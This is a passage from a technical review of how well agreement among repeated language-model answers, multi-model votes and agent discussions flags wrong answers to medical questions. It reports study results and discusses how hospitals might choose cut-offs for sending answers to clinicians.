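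The downloadable models show more clearly that a model can do well on one of ranking, calibration and accuracy but poorly on another. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest, had the highest overall AUROC at the study's standard temperature of 0.6 but was among the worst calibrated. In obstetrics and gynaecology, it answered only about half the questions correctly, yet it separated its right and wrong answers better than the larger models did. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (89% against 85%) but less well calibrated.

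At a temperature of 1, the AUROC ranged from 0.665 for Mistral-7B to 0.898 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, and Llama-3.2-3B reached 0.868 with an accuracy of only 42%. These results are much better than those of Eryılmaz and colleagues, and the sampling method probably explains some of the difference. Testoni and Calixto shuffled the answer options before each sample, as Medprompt does, so a model that favours one position in the list would give scattered answers instead of a unanimous wrong one. A hospital could do the same, but only for questions with listed options.

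Entropy also separated right from wrong answers less well on the harder types of question, and the models did worst on questions about procedures and operations. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra biomedical training, had the highest accuracy on procedures (71.5%) but the worst calibration and AUROC of the models compared, so a surgical department choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the model whose uncertainty scores were least useful for spotting errors.

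Testoni and Calixto also tried using repeated answers to produce a shortlist, a method called conformal prediction:

1. The model answers past questions 20 times each.
2. The software finds the smallest share of votes that an option needs for the shortlist to include the correct answer on about 90% of these questions.
3. For a new question, every option with at least that share of 20 new votes goes on the list.

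For Llama-3.1-70B, the required share was 35%, or seven of 20 votes. Its shortlists averaged 1.08 options but contained the correct answer for only 85.5% of new questions, and they missed the 90% target in all six common specialties. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the requirement was five votes. Its shortlists averaged 1.18 options and contained the correct answer 93.8% of the time. Llama's cut-off also failed to carry over to new questions, even though they came from the same source.

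### Two results from one obstetrics study

The highest AUROC in this literature is 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.91–1.00), which Penny-Dimri and colleagues obtained using the semantic entropy of GPT-4o's answers on 105 obstetrics and gynaecology questions that three specialists graded. On the full set of 1,670 questions, the same model and method had an AUROC of 0.76.

For the full set, GPT-4o did the grading itself, by testing whether its leading answer and the reference answer entailed each other. The researchers conclude that it does this badly and that 0.76 therefore understates how well semantic entropy works. Grading mistakes do pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose the true AUROC is A, half the answers are correct (as they were in the full set), and the grader misjudges a random share e of them. Then

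measured AUROC = A(1 − 2e) + e

To bring 0.97 down to 0.76 by this route alone, GPT-4o would have had to misgrade about 22% of the answers.

That is possible, but the results for the 105 questions point to other causes. The paper reports how often the leading answer was correct, by the number of groups the software sorted the ten answers into.

| Number of groups | Correct according to the specialists | Correct according to GPT-4o |
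|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 86% |
| 2 | 11% | 32% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% |
| 5 | 5% | 11% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 0% | 50% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

The exact percentages imply that 21 questions had a single group and that the specialists accepted the leading answer on 19 of them. They accepted the leading answer on three of the other questions. The AUROC is so high because an answer was almost always correct if the software found one group and wrong if it found more.

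Overall, the specialists accepted fewer answers than GPT-4o did, and the difference was largest where the samples disagreed. The specialists would likely have accepted more if GPT-4o's main fault as a grader were rejecting correct answers with unusual wording.

This is odd, because the grouping was fully successful on only 30% of the questions. When the software mistakenly splits one correct answer into two groups, the larger group is still correct and a specialist should accept it. The explanation may be that the specialists judged the grouping in the same review as they judged whether each group matched the reference answer. If they tended to fail a badly formed group on both counts, then questions with several groups would have been marked wrong partly because of the grouping. Entropy, which is calculated from the same groups, would then have seemed to predict those errors.

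Another result suggests that the specialists graded a group of answers differently from a single answer. On the 21 questions with only one group, they accepted the group 19 times but the model's most probable answer only 12 times. That answer belonged to the group, and all the answers in it were supposed to mean the same thing.

The specialists could also see how much the model's answers disagreed, because they had the groups and the reference answer while grading. Someone who sees ten answers spread over six groups may judge each one more harshly. The test would have been fairer if each specialist had graded a single answer without seeing the others.

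The 105 questions do not look typical of the full set either. The researchers chose them at random, but GPT-4o graded its own answers as correct on at most about a third of them, compared with half of all the questions.

The lower figure of 0.76 is the safer guide, though one grading rule may have raised it too. If two groups of answers tied for largest, the researchers counted the question as wrong, even if one of the groups was correct. Ties happen only when samples disagree, so the rule turned some high-entropy questions into errors. The rule is reasonable for a system that has to give one answer, but it makes entropy look like a better predictor of error.

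The study also tested whether the type of question mattered. Accuracy was 56% on factual questions and 39% on clinical reasoning, but the AUROCs were similar, at 0.74 and 0.77, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Answer length seemed to matter more, with an AUROC of 0.88 for answers under 15 characters and 0.73 for those over 60. This difference is also uncertain, because the confidence interval for short answers runs from 0.74 to 1.00. Clinicians' questions often need long answers, for which the lower figure is more relevant.

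### Diagnosis, treatment and older models

An earlier study, which Testoni and Calixto discuss, compared diagnosis with treatment. In 2024, researchers gave four models open-ended patient scenarios, 15 times each, and physicians graded the answers. The table gives the AUROC of the best agreement-based score for each model.

| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
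| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Three of the four models did better on diagnosis than on treatment. Treatment questions may be harder for this method because they often have several acceptable answers. If two antibiotics would both cure an infection, samples that split between them disagree even though neither answer is wrong.

But the diagnosis questions also included 200 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on which the models were right only 14–32% of the time, and the treatment questions included nothing comparable. A wide mix of easy and hard questions raises the AUROC. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 hard questions correctly, the AUROC is 0.6, and a fifth of the wrong answers are unanimous. Adding 100 easy questions that the model answers correctly and unanimously raises the AUROC to 0.8, but the system is no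 better at finding errors among the hard questions, which are the ones a clinician is likely to ask.

The 2024 study also found that the best method for ranking answers was poorly calibrated. This method compared answers through embeddings and gave AUROCs of 0.68–0.79, but nearly all the similarity values lay between 0.8 and 1, so a clinician could not read them as the chance of being right. Having GPT-4 count the matching answers gave slightly lower AUROCs (0.66–0.74), but its counts were closer to the true accuracy.

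The weakest results come from *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering* (Wu, Yu and Zhou, 2024), which tested two small versions of Llama 2 with five samples per question at a temperature of 0.5.

| Benchmark | Semantic entropy, 7B model | Semantic entropy, 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.632 | 0.569 |
| MedQA | 0.515 | 0.490 |
| MedMCQA | 0.468 | 0.525 |

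On the two examination benchmarks, semantic entropy predicted errors no better than chance. The smaller model answered only 30% of MedQA questions and 34% of MedMCQA questions correctly, so many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. No measure of disagreement can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, because both come with the same disagreement.

Wu and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally perform poorly in medicine, but their results support this only for the models and settings they used. Testoni and Calixto obtained a far higher AUROC with Llama-3.2-3B, which is smaller than either of Wu and colleagues' models, using ten samples and shuffled options.

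One method measures disagreement within the model's explanation of its answer. The model writes a step-by-step explanation and a question to check each step. It answers each question twice, first without seeing the explanation and then with the relevant step shown. The uncertainty score is the share of steps on which the two answers differ. For example, if an explanation links ringed sideroblasts, a type of abnormal red-cell precursor, to iron overload, the checking question might ask what condition they usually indicate. The method's average AUROC was 0.586, which was better than the 0.533 for semantic entropy but still weak.

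### When the patient's story is incomplete

Exam questions contain all the information needed to answer them, but a patient's first message to a clinic may mention only a stomach ache. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested confidence scores as models saw more of each case. They used 583 cases from synthetic patient records, real doctor-patient conversations and MedQA. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 diagnosed each case, without answer options, after seeing 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of it.

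The researchers compared 27 confidence measures, 13 of which used repeated answers. The table shows the best of these 13 in each setting, next to the best measure based on the model's stated confidence.

| Model and cases | Best measure using repeated answers | Best measure using stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, synthetic patients | 0.652 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1, real conversations | 0.628 | 0.636 |
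| Llama-3.1, MedQA | 0.685 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4.1, synthetic patients | 0.622 | 0.682 |
| GPT-4.1, real conversations | 0.593 | 0.628 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 0.667 | 0.642 |

Even these modest figures are optimistic, because the researchers picked the best measure after seeing the results. The best measure varied by setting, and a hospital would have to choose one in advance.

Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. Influenza, a cold and pneumonia would all be reasonable guesses, so a model's answers should vary when it is asked repeatedly. But if its training data contains far more about influenza, it may answer influenza nearly every time. High agreement then reflects how much the training data covers influenza, even though the patient has reported almost nothing that would rule out the other diseases.

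Tests that count only right and wrong answers also don't measure whether there was enough information to justify confidence. If a patient mentions stomach pain and fever, a diagnosis of food poisoning may turn out to be correct, but appendicitis would fit the same symptoms. These tests reward high confidence in such cases, while a careful doctor would ask more questions first.

The researchers therefore also measured whether confidence rose along with accuracy as the model saw more of each case. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between plain agreement and accuracy was 0.83 on MedQA, 0.36 on the real conversations and 0.11 on the synthetic patients. For stated confidence, it was at least 0.98 on all three. Each correlation is based on six points, one per level of information, so only large differences like these are informative.

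In another test, an AI agent questioned simulated patients and made a diagnosis once its confidence passed a threshold. When confidence was measured by plain agreement among its answers, the agent was right 30% of the time, after an average of 18 utterances. When stated confidence was used instead, it asked for more information before diagnosing and was right 36% of the time, after an average of 25 utterances.

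Ren and colleagues' own method, MedConf, matched that accuracy in about 18 utterances. It searches medical texts for the symptoms of the proposed diagnosis, then has the model mark whether the patient's statements support, contradict or omit each one. The model turns these marks into a confidence score, giving more weight to the important symptoms. MedConf's AUROC was 0.672–0.796, the highest in all six settings. The size of its advantage is uncertain, because the paper gives two values, 0.722 and 0.772, for what appears to be the same test of Llama-3.1 on synthetic patients. MedConf still addresses a weakness of repeated sampling, since a missing symptom can lower confidence even when every sample agrees.

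### The results side by side

The newest commercial model in these tests is Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and its result is based on 94 cases. The studies graded answers differently and used different mixes of easy and hard questions, so small differences between rows of the table below mean little.

| Task | Model | Samples per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long patient records | Downloadable models, 2026 study | 10 | 0.73 |
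| Biomedical research questions | Downloadable models, 2026 study | 10 | 0.69 |
| Research abstracts (yes, no or maybe) | Downloadable models, 2026 study | 10 | 0.58 |
| Emergency department disposition | Downloadable models, 2026 study | 10 | 0.56 |
| Ultrasound cases | Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 0.79; 0.83 with stated confidence |
| Ultrasound cases | GPT-5 | 20 | 0.74; 0.77 with stated confidence |
| Ultrasound cases | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20 | 0.67; 0.68 with stated confidence |
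| Ultrasound cases | GPT-4o | 20 | 0.58; 0.63 with stated confidence |
| Examination questions, options shuffled | Ten downloadable models | 10 | 0.67–0.90 |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology, short answers | GPT-4o | 10 | 0.76; 0.97 on 105 questions graded by specialists |
| Open-ended diagnosis | GPT-4 | 15 | 0.79 |
| Open-ended treatment | GPT-4 | 15 | 0.71 |
| Medical benchmarks | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 5 | 0.47–0.63 |
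| Diagnosis from partial information | GPT-4.1 | Several | 0.59–0.67 |

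## Whether several models or discussing agents give a better signal

Answers sampled from one model reflect the same training data and the same misconceptions. Some developers therefore collect answers from different models, or give copies of one model different specialist roles, such as cardiologist and neurologist. They hope the mistakes will differ, which would make agreement stronger evidence that an answer is correct.

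Agreement between two models is a weaker signal when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose two models each get 20% of a set of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of the questions and they choose the same wrong option on only about 1.3%, so about one agreed answer in 50 is wrong. Now suppose they tend to miss the same questions, with both wrong on 12% and choosing the same wrong option on 60% of those. Both are then right on 72% and they share a wrong answer on 7.2%, so one agreed answer in 11 is wrong.

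The timing of the votes matters too. Some systems collect the answers separately and count them. In others, the agents (here, copies of a model, each with its own instructions) read one another's reasoning, or a summary of it, and then vote again. Votes cast after a discussion are not independent, even if the agents run on different models.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models chose among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it was 42%, compared with an expected 13%. Models chose the same wrong option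 more often if they shared a company or architecture, and more accurate models also did so, even when they came from different companies.

Faulty questions may explain part of this. If an answer key is wrong, good models will agree on an answer that is marked wrong. Such questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's errors, so they could also partly explain why agreement on errors rises with accuracy.

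Models from different companies can also consistently repeat the same errors, so even unanimous agreement between them does not prove that an answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they often chose the same option with high confidence. The test was small, and one comparison, based on only 12 questions that both models missed, was not statistically significant.

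Voting helps less when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy, since their votes counted as much as the best model's. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so when the vote was wrong, at least one model almost always disagreed. But some of the 15 models will also disagree on many questions that the vote gets right, so a system that deferred at any disagreement might defer too often to be useful.

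*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) derives a general limit: if β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. Researchers often report how strongly errors correlate between pairs of models, but two invented sets of four questions show that these correlations do not determine β.

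| Question | Models that are wrong, first set | Models that are wrong, second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both sets, each model misses two questions and each pair has one miss in common, so the pairwise correlations are identical. The limit is 75% for the first set, and a majority vote reaches it. The limit is 100% for the second set, but a majority vote scores only 25% if the two models that are wrong choose the same option each time. Voting can therefore fall far short of a high limit.

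Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed the same 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate expected from the pairwise correlations between models. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, the rate of universal failure was 12.7%. With options, at least one of many models may guess correctly. A clinician's question usually has no options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every model fails.

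### Votes across models on medical questions

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested majority votes on 200 text-only radiology questions. They formed four teams of three downloadable models and counted the questions on which all three members chose the same wrong option. On average, the teams were slightly less accurate than their best member. The table shows two of the teams, with and without text retrieved from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site.

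| Team | Retrieved text | Vote was wrong | All three chose the same wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 | No | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 | Yes | 14.0% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-R1 | No | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 13.0% | 9.0% |

Without retrieved text, deferring every question on which the models disagreed would have caught two thirds of the first team's errors and about half of the second's. It would also have deferred some correct answers. With retrieved text, the second team made fewer errors, but disagreement would have caught less than a third of them. All three models read the same text, which may have led them to the same mistakes. However, unanimous errors rose by only four, which could be due to chance.

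Weighting the votes by each model's record is another option. *Large Language Model Synergy for Ensemble Learning in Medical Question Answering* (2025) combined four older models with about 13 billion parameters each. It adjusted each model's weight according to its error rate E on training questions:

α = ½ ln[(1 − E) / E]

A model that is wrong 20% of the time gets an adjustment of +0.69, and one that is wrong 40% of the time gets +0.20. The formula suits decisions between two options. The adjustment is negative above an error rate of 50%, even though a model that answers 35% of four-option questions correctly still does better than guessing.

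A second method grouped similarly worded questions and learned separate weights for each group, in case one model was better at short factual questions and another at patient histories.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Weighted vote | Separate weights for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 32.0% | 35.8% | 38.0% |
| PubMedQA | 95.3% | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| MedQA | 37.3% | 37.3% | 38.1% |

On MedQA, one model was far ahead of the other three, and the weighted vote equaled its score. GPT-4, which was not part of the vote, scored 71% on a sample of 200 MedMCQA questions, so switching to a better model would have helped far more than combining these four. The study measured only accuracy and did not test whether disagreement among the models predicted errors.

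### Specialist roles on one model

Role instructions are cheaper to arrange than a second model, since one model can play every part. Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, four roles: lung specialist, cardiologist, neurologist and gastroenterologist. In this system, called MARC, each agent answers separately and states its confidence. The system then checks each explanation with the method from Wu and colleagues, which asks questions about its claims with and without the explanation in view. If a share I of the paired answers conflict, the agent's stated confidence C falls to

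S = C × (1 − I)

An agent with a confidence of 0.9 and one conflict among four questions gets a score of 0.675. The system adds up the scores of the agents that chose each option and returns the option with the highest total. The table gives the results on 250 MedQA questions.

| System | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung specialist alone | 54.4% | 0.355 | 0.574 |
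| Lung specialist with checks | 54.4% | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| Four specialists, no checks | 57.2% | 0.336 | 0.587 |
| Four specialists with checks | 59.2% | 0.091 | 0.630 |

The roles seem to have contributed little. The vote among four specialists was 57.2% accurate, 2.8 points better than the lung specialist, but the four specialists' average accuracy was also 57.2%, so the vote was no better than picking one at random. The full system answered five more questions correctly, a gain of another two points. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the checks, which lowered the average confidence from about 90% to 57%, close to the true accuracy.

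Martinez also used only questions on which the four specialists initially disagreed, which excluded every unanimous answer, right or wrong. The results therefore apply only to questions that a simple disagreement rule would already have flagged, and cannot show whether agreement among specialists is trustworthy. Martinez did not compare the specialists with four runs of the same unspecialised prompt, which would have isolated the effect of the roles.

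### What happens when agents confer

*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, from November 2026, makes that comparison and also tests discussion. Its system follows five steps:

1. The model names three specialist roles relevant to the question.
2. Three agents, one for each role, analyse the question separately and cast an initial vote.
3. The model summarises their analyses in a report of three to five sentences.
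4. Each agent reads the report and the beginning of its own analysis, then votes again.
5. The model reads the revised positions and gives a final answer.

The whole procedure takes nine model calls. The researchers ran it with three downloadable models on 1,272 English questions from MedQA and 2,000 Vietnamese questions from the VM14K benchmark. For comparison, they sampled five answers with reasoning from each model, without roles or discussion, and used the most common answer.

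| Questions and model | Vote over five samples | Majority of initial votes | Final answer after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Qwen3-32B | 86.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| English, Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| English, Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Vietnamese, Qwen3-32B | 71.9% | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| Vietnamese, Llama-3.3-70B | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| Vietnamese, Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 47.9% | 49.1% |

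Discussion changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points compared with counting the initial votes. On the English questions, discussion was less accurate than five independent samples for every model, and the difference was significant for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Vietnamese questions.

It had a much larger effect on agreement. The next table shows the share of questions with a unanimous vote, the share with a unanimous wrong vote, and the AUROC for using agreement to detect wrong answers, converted from the paper's 0 to 100 scale to 0 to 1.

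| Questions and model | Unanimous, before and after | Unanimous and wrong, before and after | AUROC, before and after | AUROC, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Qwen3-32B | 81% → 97% | 8% → 15% | 0.692 → 0.543 | 0.781 |
| English, Llama-3.3-70B | 90% → 96% | 5% → 8% | 0.678 → 0.573 | 0.744 |
| English, Llama-3.1-8B | 56% → 84% | 11% → 24% | 0.669 → 0.572 | 0.741 |
| Vietnamese, Qwen3-32B | 72% → 95% | 15% → 26% | 0.654 → 0.536 | 0.702 |
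| Vietnamese, Llama-3.3-70B | 79% → 91% | 19% → 26% | 0.625 → 0.550 | 0.659 |
| Vietnamese, Llama-3.1-8B | 41% → 65% | 15% → 30% | 0.621 → 0.561 | 0.679 |

After discussion, agreement was only slightly better than chance at detecting errors. If a hospital running Qwen3-32B used the revised votes to choose a fifth of the English questions to defer, 15.5% of the remaining answers would be wrong, compared with 16.7% with no deferral. With the initial votes, 10.2% would be wrong.

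Five independent samples gave the best signal in every row, but the comparison is not entirely even because five votes can distinguish more levels of agreement than three, and the researchers drew these samples at a temperature of 0.5 but ran the agents at 0.3. With only three samples, the AUROC was 0.628–0.740, still slightly above that of the initial votes in every row.

On the English questions, giving copies of a model specialist roles, such as cardiologist and neurologist, did not make their agreement noticeably more informative than plain repetition. The researchers also ran each model three times without roles, at the agents' temperature, and graded both signals against the same final answers. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.667–0.707 without roles and 0.669–0.692 with them.

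### Why discussion removes the warning

Agents that are unanimous after discussion may have agreed from the start or may have begun split two to one, and a clinician who saw only the final vote could not tell which. On the English questions, the final answer was right 81–94% of the time when the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58–63% of the time when they had been split and then became unanimous.

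Dissenting agents usually switched to the majority's answer, at almost the same rate whether the majority was right or wrong. When a lone agent had the correct answer and the other two agreed on a wrong one, it switched in 59–72% of cases. When the lone agent was wrong and the other two were right, it switched in 63–78%.

A simplified example shows why this destroys the signal. Suppose three agents split two to one on 100 questions, and the majority is right on 60 of them and the dissenter on the other 40.

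| How dissenters behave | Become unanimous | Remain split |
|---|---|---|
| 60% switch, whether right or wrong | 36 right, 24 wrong | 24 right, 16 wrong |
| Only those who are wrong switch | 60 right, 0 wrong | 0 right, 40 wrong |

Under either rule, discussion leads the agents to agree unanimously on 60 of the 100 questions. Under the first rule, the majority answer is wrong on 40% of both the unanimous and the split questions, so the remaining disagreement gives no information about which answers are wrong. Under the second rule, the majority answer is wrong on every question that remains split.

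The researchers tested this idea by simulating the revised votes for the two-to-one splits and keeping all other votes as recorded. When dissenters switched at the same rate whether they were right or wrong, the AUROC fell to 0.54–0.57, as it had in the experiment. When only wrong dissenters switched, it was 0.61–0.68, close to its value before discussion, although almost as many votes were unanimous. Agents can therefore reach consensus without ruining the signal, but only if correct dissenters hold their position.

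The summary report was not the sole cause, because the AUROC also fell, from 0.633 to 0.553, in a version without it, where three copies of Qwen3-32B read one another's full analyses of the Vietnamese questions. The effect also remained when the researchers excluded questions that probably had faulty answer keys.

The multi-round system that Wang and colleagues tested encourages agreement more strongly. From the second round on, the model receives earlier answers and a prompt to answer "towards lower entropy". This may be another reason, besides the stopping rule, why agreement in the last round did not predict errors.

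The consultation study tested only one round of discussion, using models of 8 to 70 billion parameters without a reasoning mode. Stronger models might defend a correct minority answer more often. A prompt could also tell agents to change their vote only if they find a specific error, and the simulation suggests that this would help if the agents can tell good objections from bad ones.

### Using discussion only where votes differ

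Keeping the initial votes recovers the warning without extra model calls, because the system has already collected them. The researchers also tested an early exit, in which the system answers at once if the three initial analyses agree and otherwise completes the discussion. This took an average of 4.5–7.0 calls instead of nine, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure for every model and language. Agreement among the initial votes had an AUROC of 0.62–0.70 for these answers.

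In another design, the system takes five independent samples and starts a discussion only if fewer than four agree. This sent 5–29% of the English questions and 14–44% of the Vietnamese ones to discussion. Accuracy was 0.5–4.2 points higher than when every question was discussed. But compared with the five-sample vote, which needs no discussion, only Llama-3.1-8B on the Vietnamese questions improved significantly, from 49.7% to 51.7%.

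Discussion did not resolve the difficult cases well either. On questions with an initial two-to-one split, at least one of the three answers was right 69–93% of the time, yet the final answer was about as accurate as the initial majority. Discussion often failed to settle on a correct answer that one of the agents had already given.

### A council of three different models

The researchers repeated the Vietnamese test with Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B as the three agents.

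| Measure | Three copies of Qwen3-32B, before discussion | Three different models, before discussion | Three different models, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 72.3% | 39.6% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers | 79.8% | 86.3% | 73.5% |
| Unanimous and wrong | 14.6% | 5.4% | 20.9% |
| AUROC of agreement | 0.654 | 0.681 | 0.574 |

Before discussion, unanimity among different models was rarer and more reliable. This may be partly because Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest member, often disagreed, so only easier questions produced a unanimous vote. The AUROC, which covers all the questions, improved less. Three ordinary samples from Qwen3-32B gave an AUROC of 0.676, almost the same as the mixed council's, and five gave 0.702.

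Discussion then removed most of the benefit. As Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest agent, adopted the other models' answers, the accuracy of its votes rose from 47.5% to 63.1%, but they no longer provided a separate check on the other models. The two larger models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The council's final accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 71.9% for a vote over five samples from Qwen3-32B alone.

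A second model looks more useful when the system has to answer quickly. On the English questions, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B each answered once without written reasoning, and their agreement detected errors in the consultation system's answers with an AUROC of 0.703 for Qwen and 0.634 for Llama. Repeating the same short prompt three times on one model gave only 0.544 and 0.509, because the answers hardly varied. Three runs of one model with written reasoning did about as well as the two-model comparison for Qwen (0.707) and somewhat better for Llama (0.672).

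### Combining physicians with models

Models share more mistakes with each other than with physicians. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had submitted on an online platform with answers from five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The 2,133 cases were written descriptions with no answer options. Neither group saw the other's answers.

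Each physician could list several diagnoses in order, and each model gave five. The researchers first matched synonyms to a standard medical vocabulary. Each diagnosis then got 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the accuracy of the physician or model that gave it. The diagnosis with the highest total came first in the combined list.

The five models combined placed the correct diagnosis in the top five more often than any single model did, but their top diagnosis was correct only about as often as the best model's. Adding physicians improved the results further, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians also helped more than adding another physician.

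The models did not list the correct diagnosis at all in 34–54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30–38% of these cases, an individual physician had listed it, most often in first place. Groups of five physicians listed it in 55–65% of these cases. Two models that were both wrong gave the same top diagnosis more often than a model and a physician who were both wrong. This explains how a less accurate physician can improve a more accurate model's result, because both add support to the correct diagnosis while their errors are spread across different diagnoses.

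The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may leave fewer errors for physicians to correct. The platform's editors chose cases for their teaching value, so the gains could be smaller in ordinary practice. The study measured the accuracy of the combined diagnosis but did not test how well disagreement between a physician and a model predicts error.

The randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, however, found no sign that clinicians working with AI did better than the AI alone. Seventy clinicians worked on diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis that pointed out where they agreed and disagreed. The synthesis helped the clinicians, who averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%,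 which was not significantly different from the clinicians' score with AI in either order.

Agreement between a clinician and an AI is also weaker evidence that a diagnosis is correct when the clinician has already seen the AI's answer. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose the AI's top-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time and a diagnosis from its list 84.2% of the time. Because the clinicians could see that list when they decided, the review treats these figures as concordance and not as independent evidence of accuracy. Some of the agreement may have come from clinicians following the list, much as the dissenting agents followed the majority.

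When a system must decide which answers to defer, recording a physician's diagnosis before showing the AI's is the most promising arrangement. A second model can also add information if it votes separately, though less if it shares the first model's errors. Giving one model several specialist roles added nothing measurable beyond repeated sampling, and discussion mostly increased agreement. Discussion could still help if it brought in evidence that the first votes lacked, as ProbeGuard's search for counter-evidence does, but the system should keep the original votes either way.

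## Which answers go to a clinician and what review catches

A hospital has to set a cut-off to turn a disagreement score into a deferral rule. It can run the model on past cases with known answers and calculate the coverage and selective risk at each possible cut-off. One option is to defer the less confident half, which raised accuracy on the remaining questions by 4 to 10 points in the study by Eryılmaz and colleagues.

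### Choosing a cut-off

Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tie the choice to a hospital's working constraints and its appetite for risk. Their system estimates the probability p that a medical report describes a given disorder, and ranks the reports by

confidence = 2 × |p − 0.5|

A report with a probability of 0.6 has a confidence of 0.2, so it goes to a clinician before a report with a probability of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.9. A clinic with time for 20 reviews a day could review the 20 reports with the lowest confidence. The drawback is that a clinician might review a report on a quiet day but not review the same report on a busy one.

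A fixed cut-off avoids this, and a hospital could base it on costs. Sending an answer for review is worthwhile if

p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, r is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong answer, L is the harm from an uncorrected error, and c is the cost of a review. If reviewers correct 80% of wrong answers and the harm from an uncorrected error equals the cost of 20 reviews, the hospital should review every answer with more than a 6% chance of being wrong. Entropy does not give that chance directly, so the hospital has to estimate it from its own cases. The estimate holds only for similar cases, as does ProbeGuard's formal error guarantee.

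Wienholt and colleagues set their entropy cut-offs at 0.6 and 0.3, about half and a quarter of the maximum for 15 samples, rather than deriving them from error rates. They suggest the stricter cut-off, 0.3, for diagnostic advice and 0.6 for lower-risk screening in which a person stays involved. They recommend recalibrating the cut-offs for each model and use.

The stricter cut-off is more lenient than it looks when the samples split between only two answers.

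| How the 15 answers split | Entropy (base 10) | Result at a cut-off of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 2 and 1 | 0.273 | Answered |
| 9 and 6 | 0.292 | Answered |
| 8 and 7 | 0.3001 | Deferred |
| 12, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.313 | Deferred |

The system would answer a question on which the 15 samples split nine to six between two diagnoses, but defer one on which 12 agreed and the other three each gave a different answer. A hospital that worries more about a close split between two diagnoses than about a few outlying answers could also require a minimum level of agreement.

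### The radiology filter in numbers of cases

The table below converts the results of Wienholt and colleagues from percentages into numbers of questions, out of 706, to show how much work a cut-off creates.

| Model and cut-off | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Deferred, model was right | Deferred, model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no filter | 365 | 341 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 329 | 170 | 36 | 171 |
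| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 255 | 79 | 110 | 262 |
| GPT-4.1, no filter | 387 | 319 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 378 | 248 | 9 | 71 |
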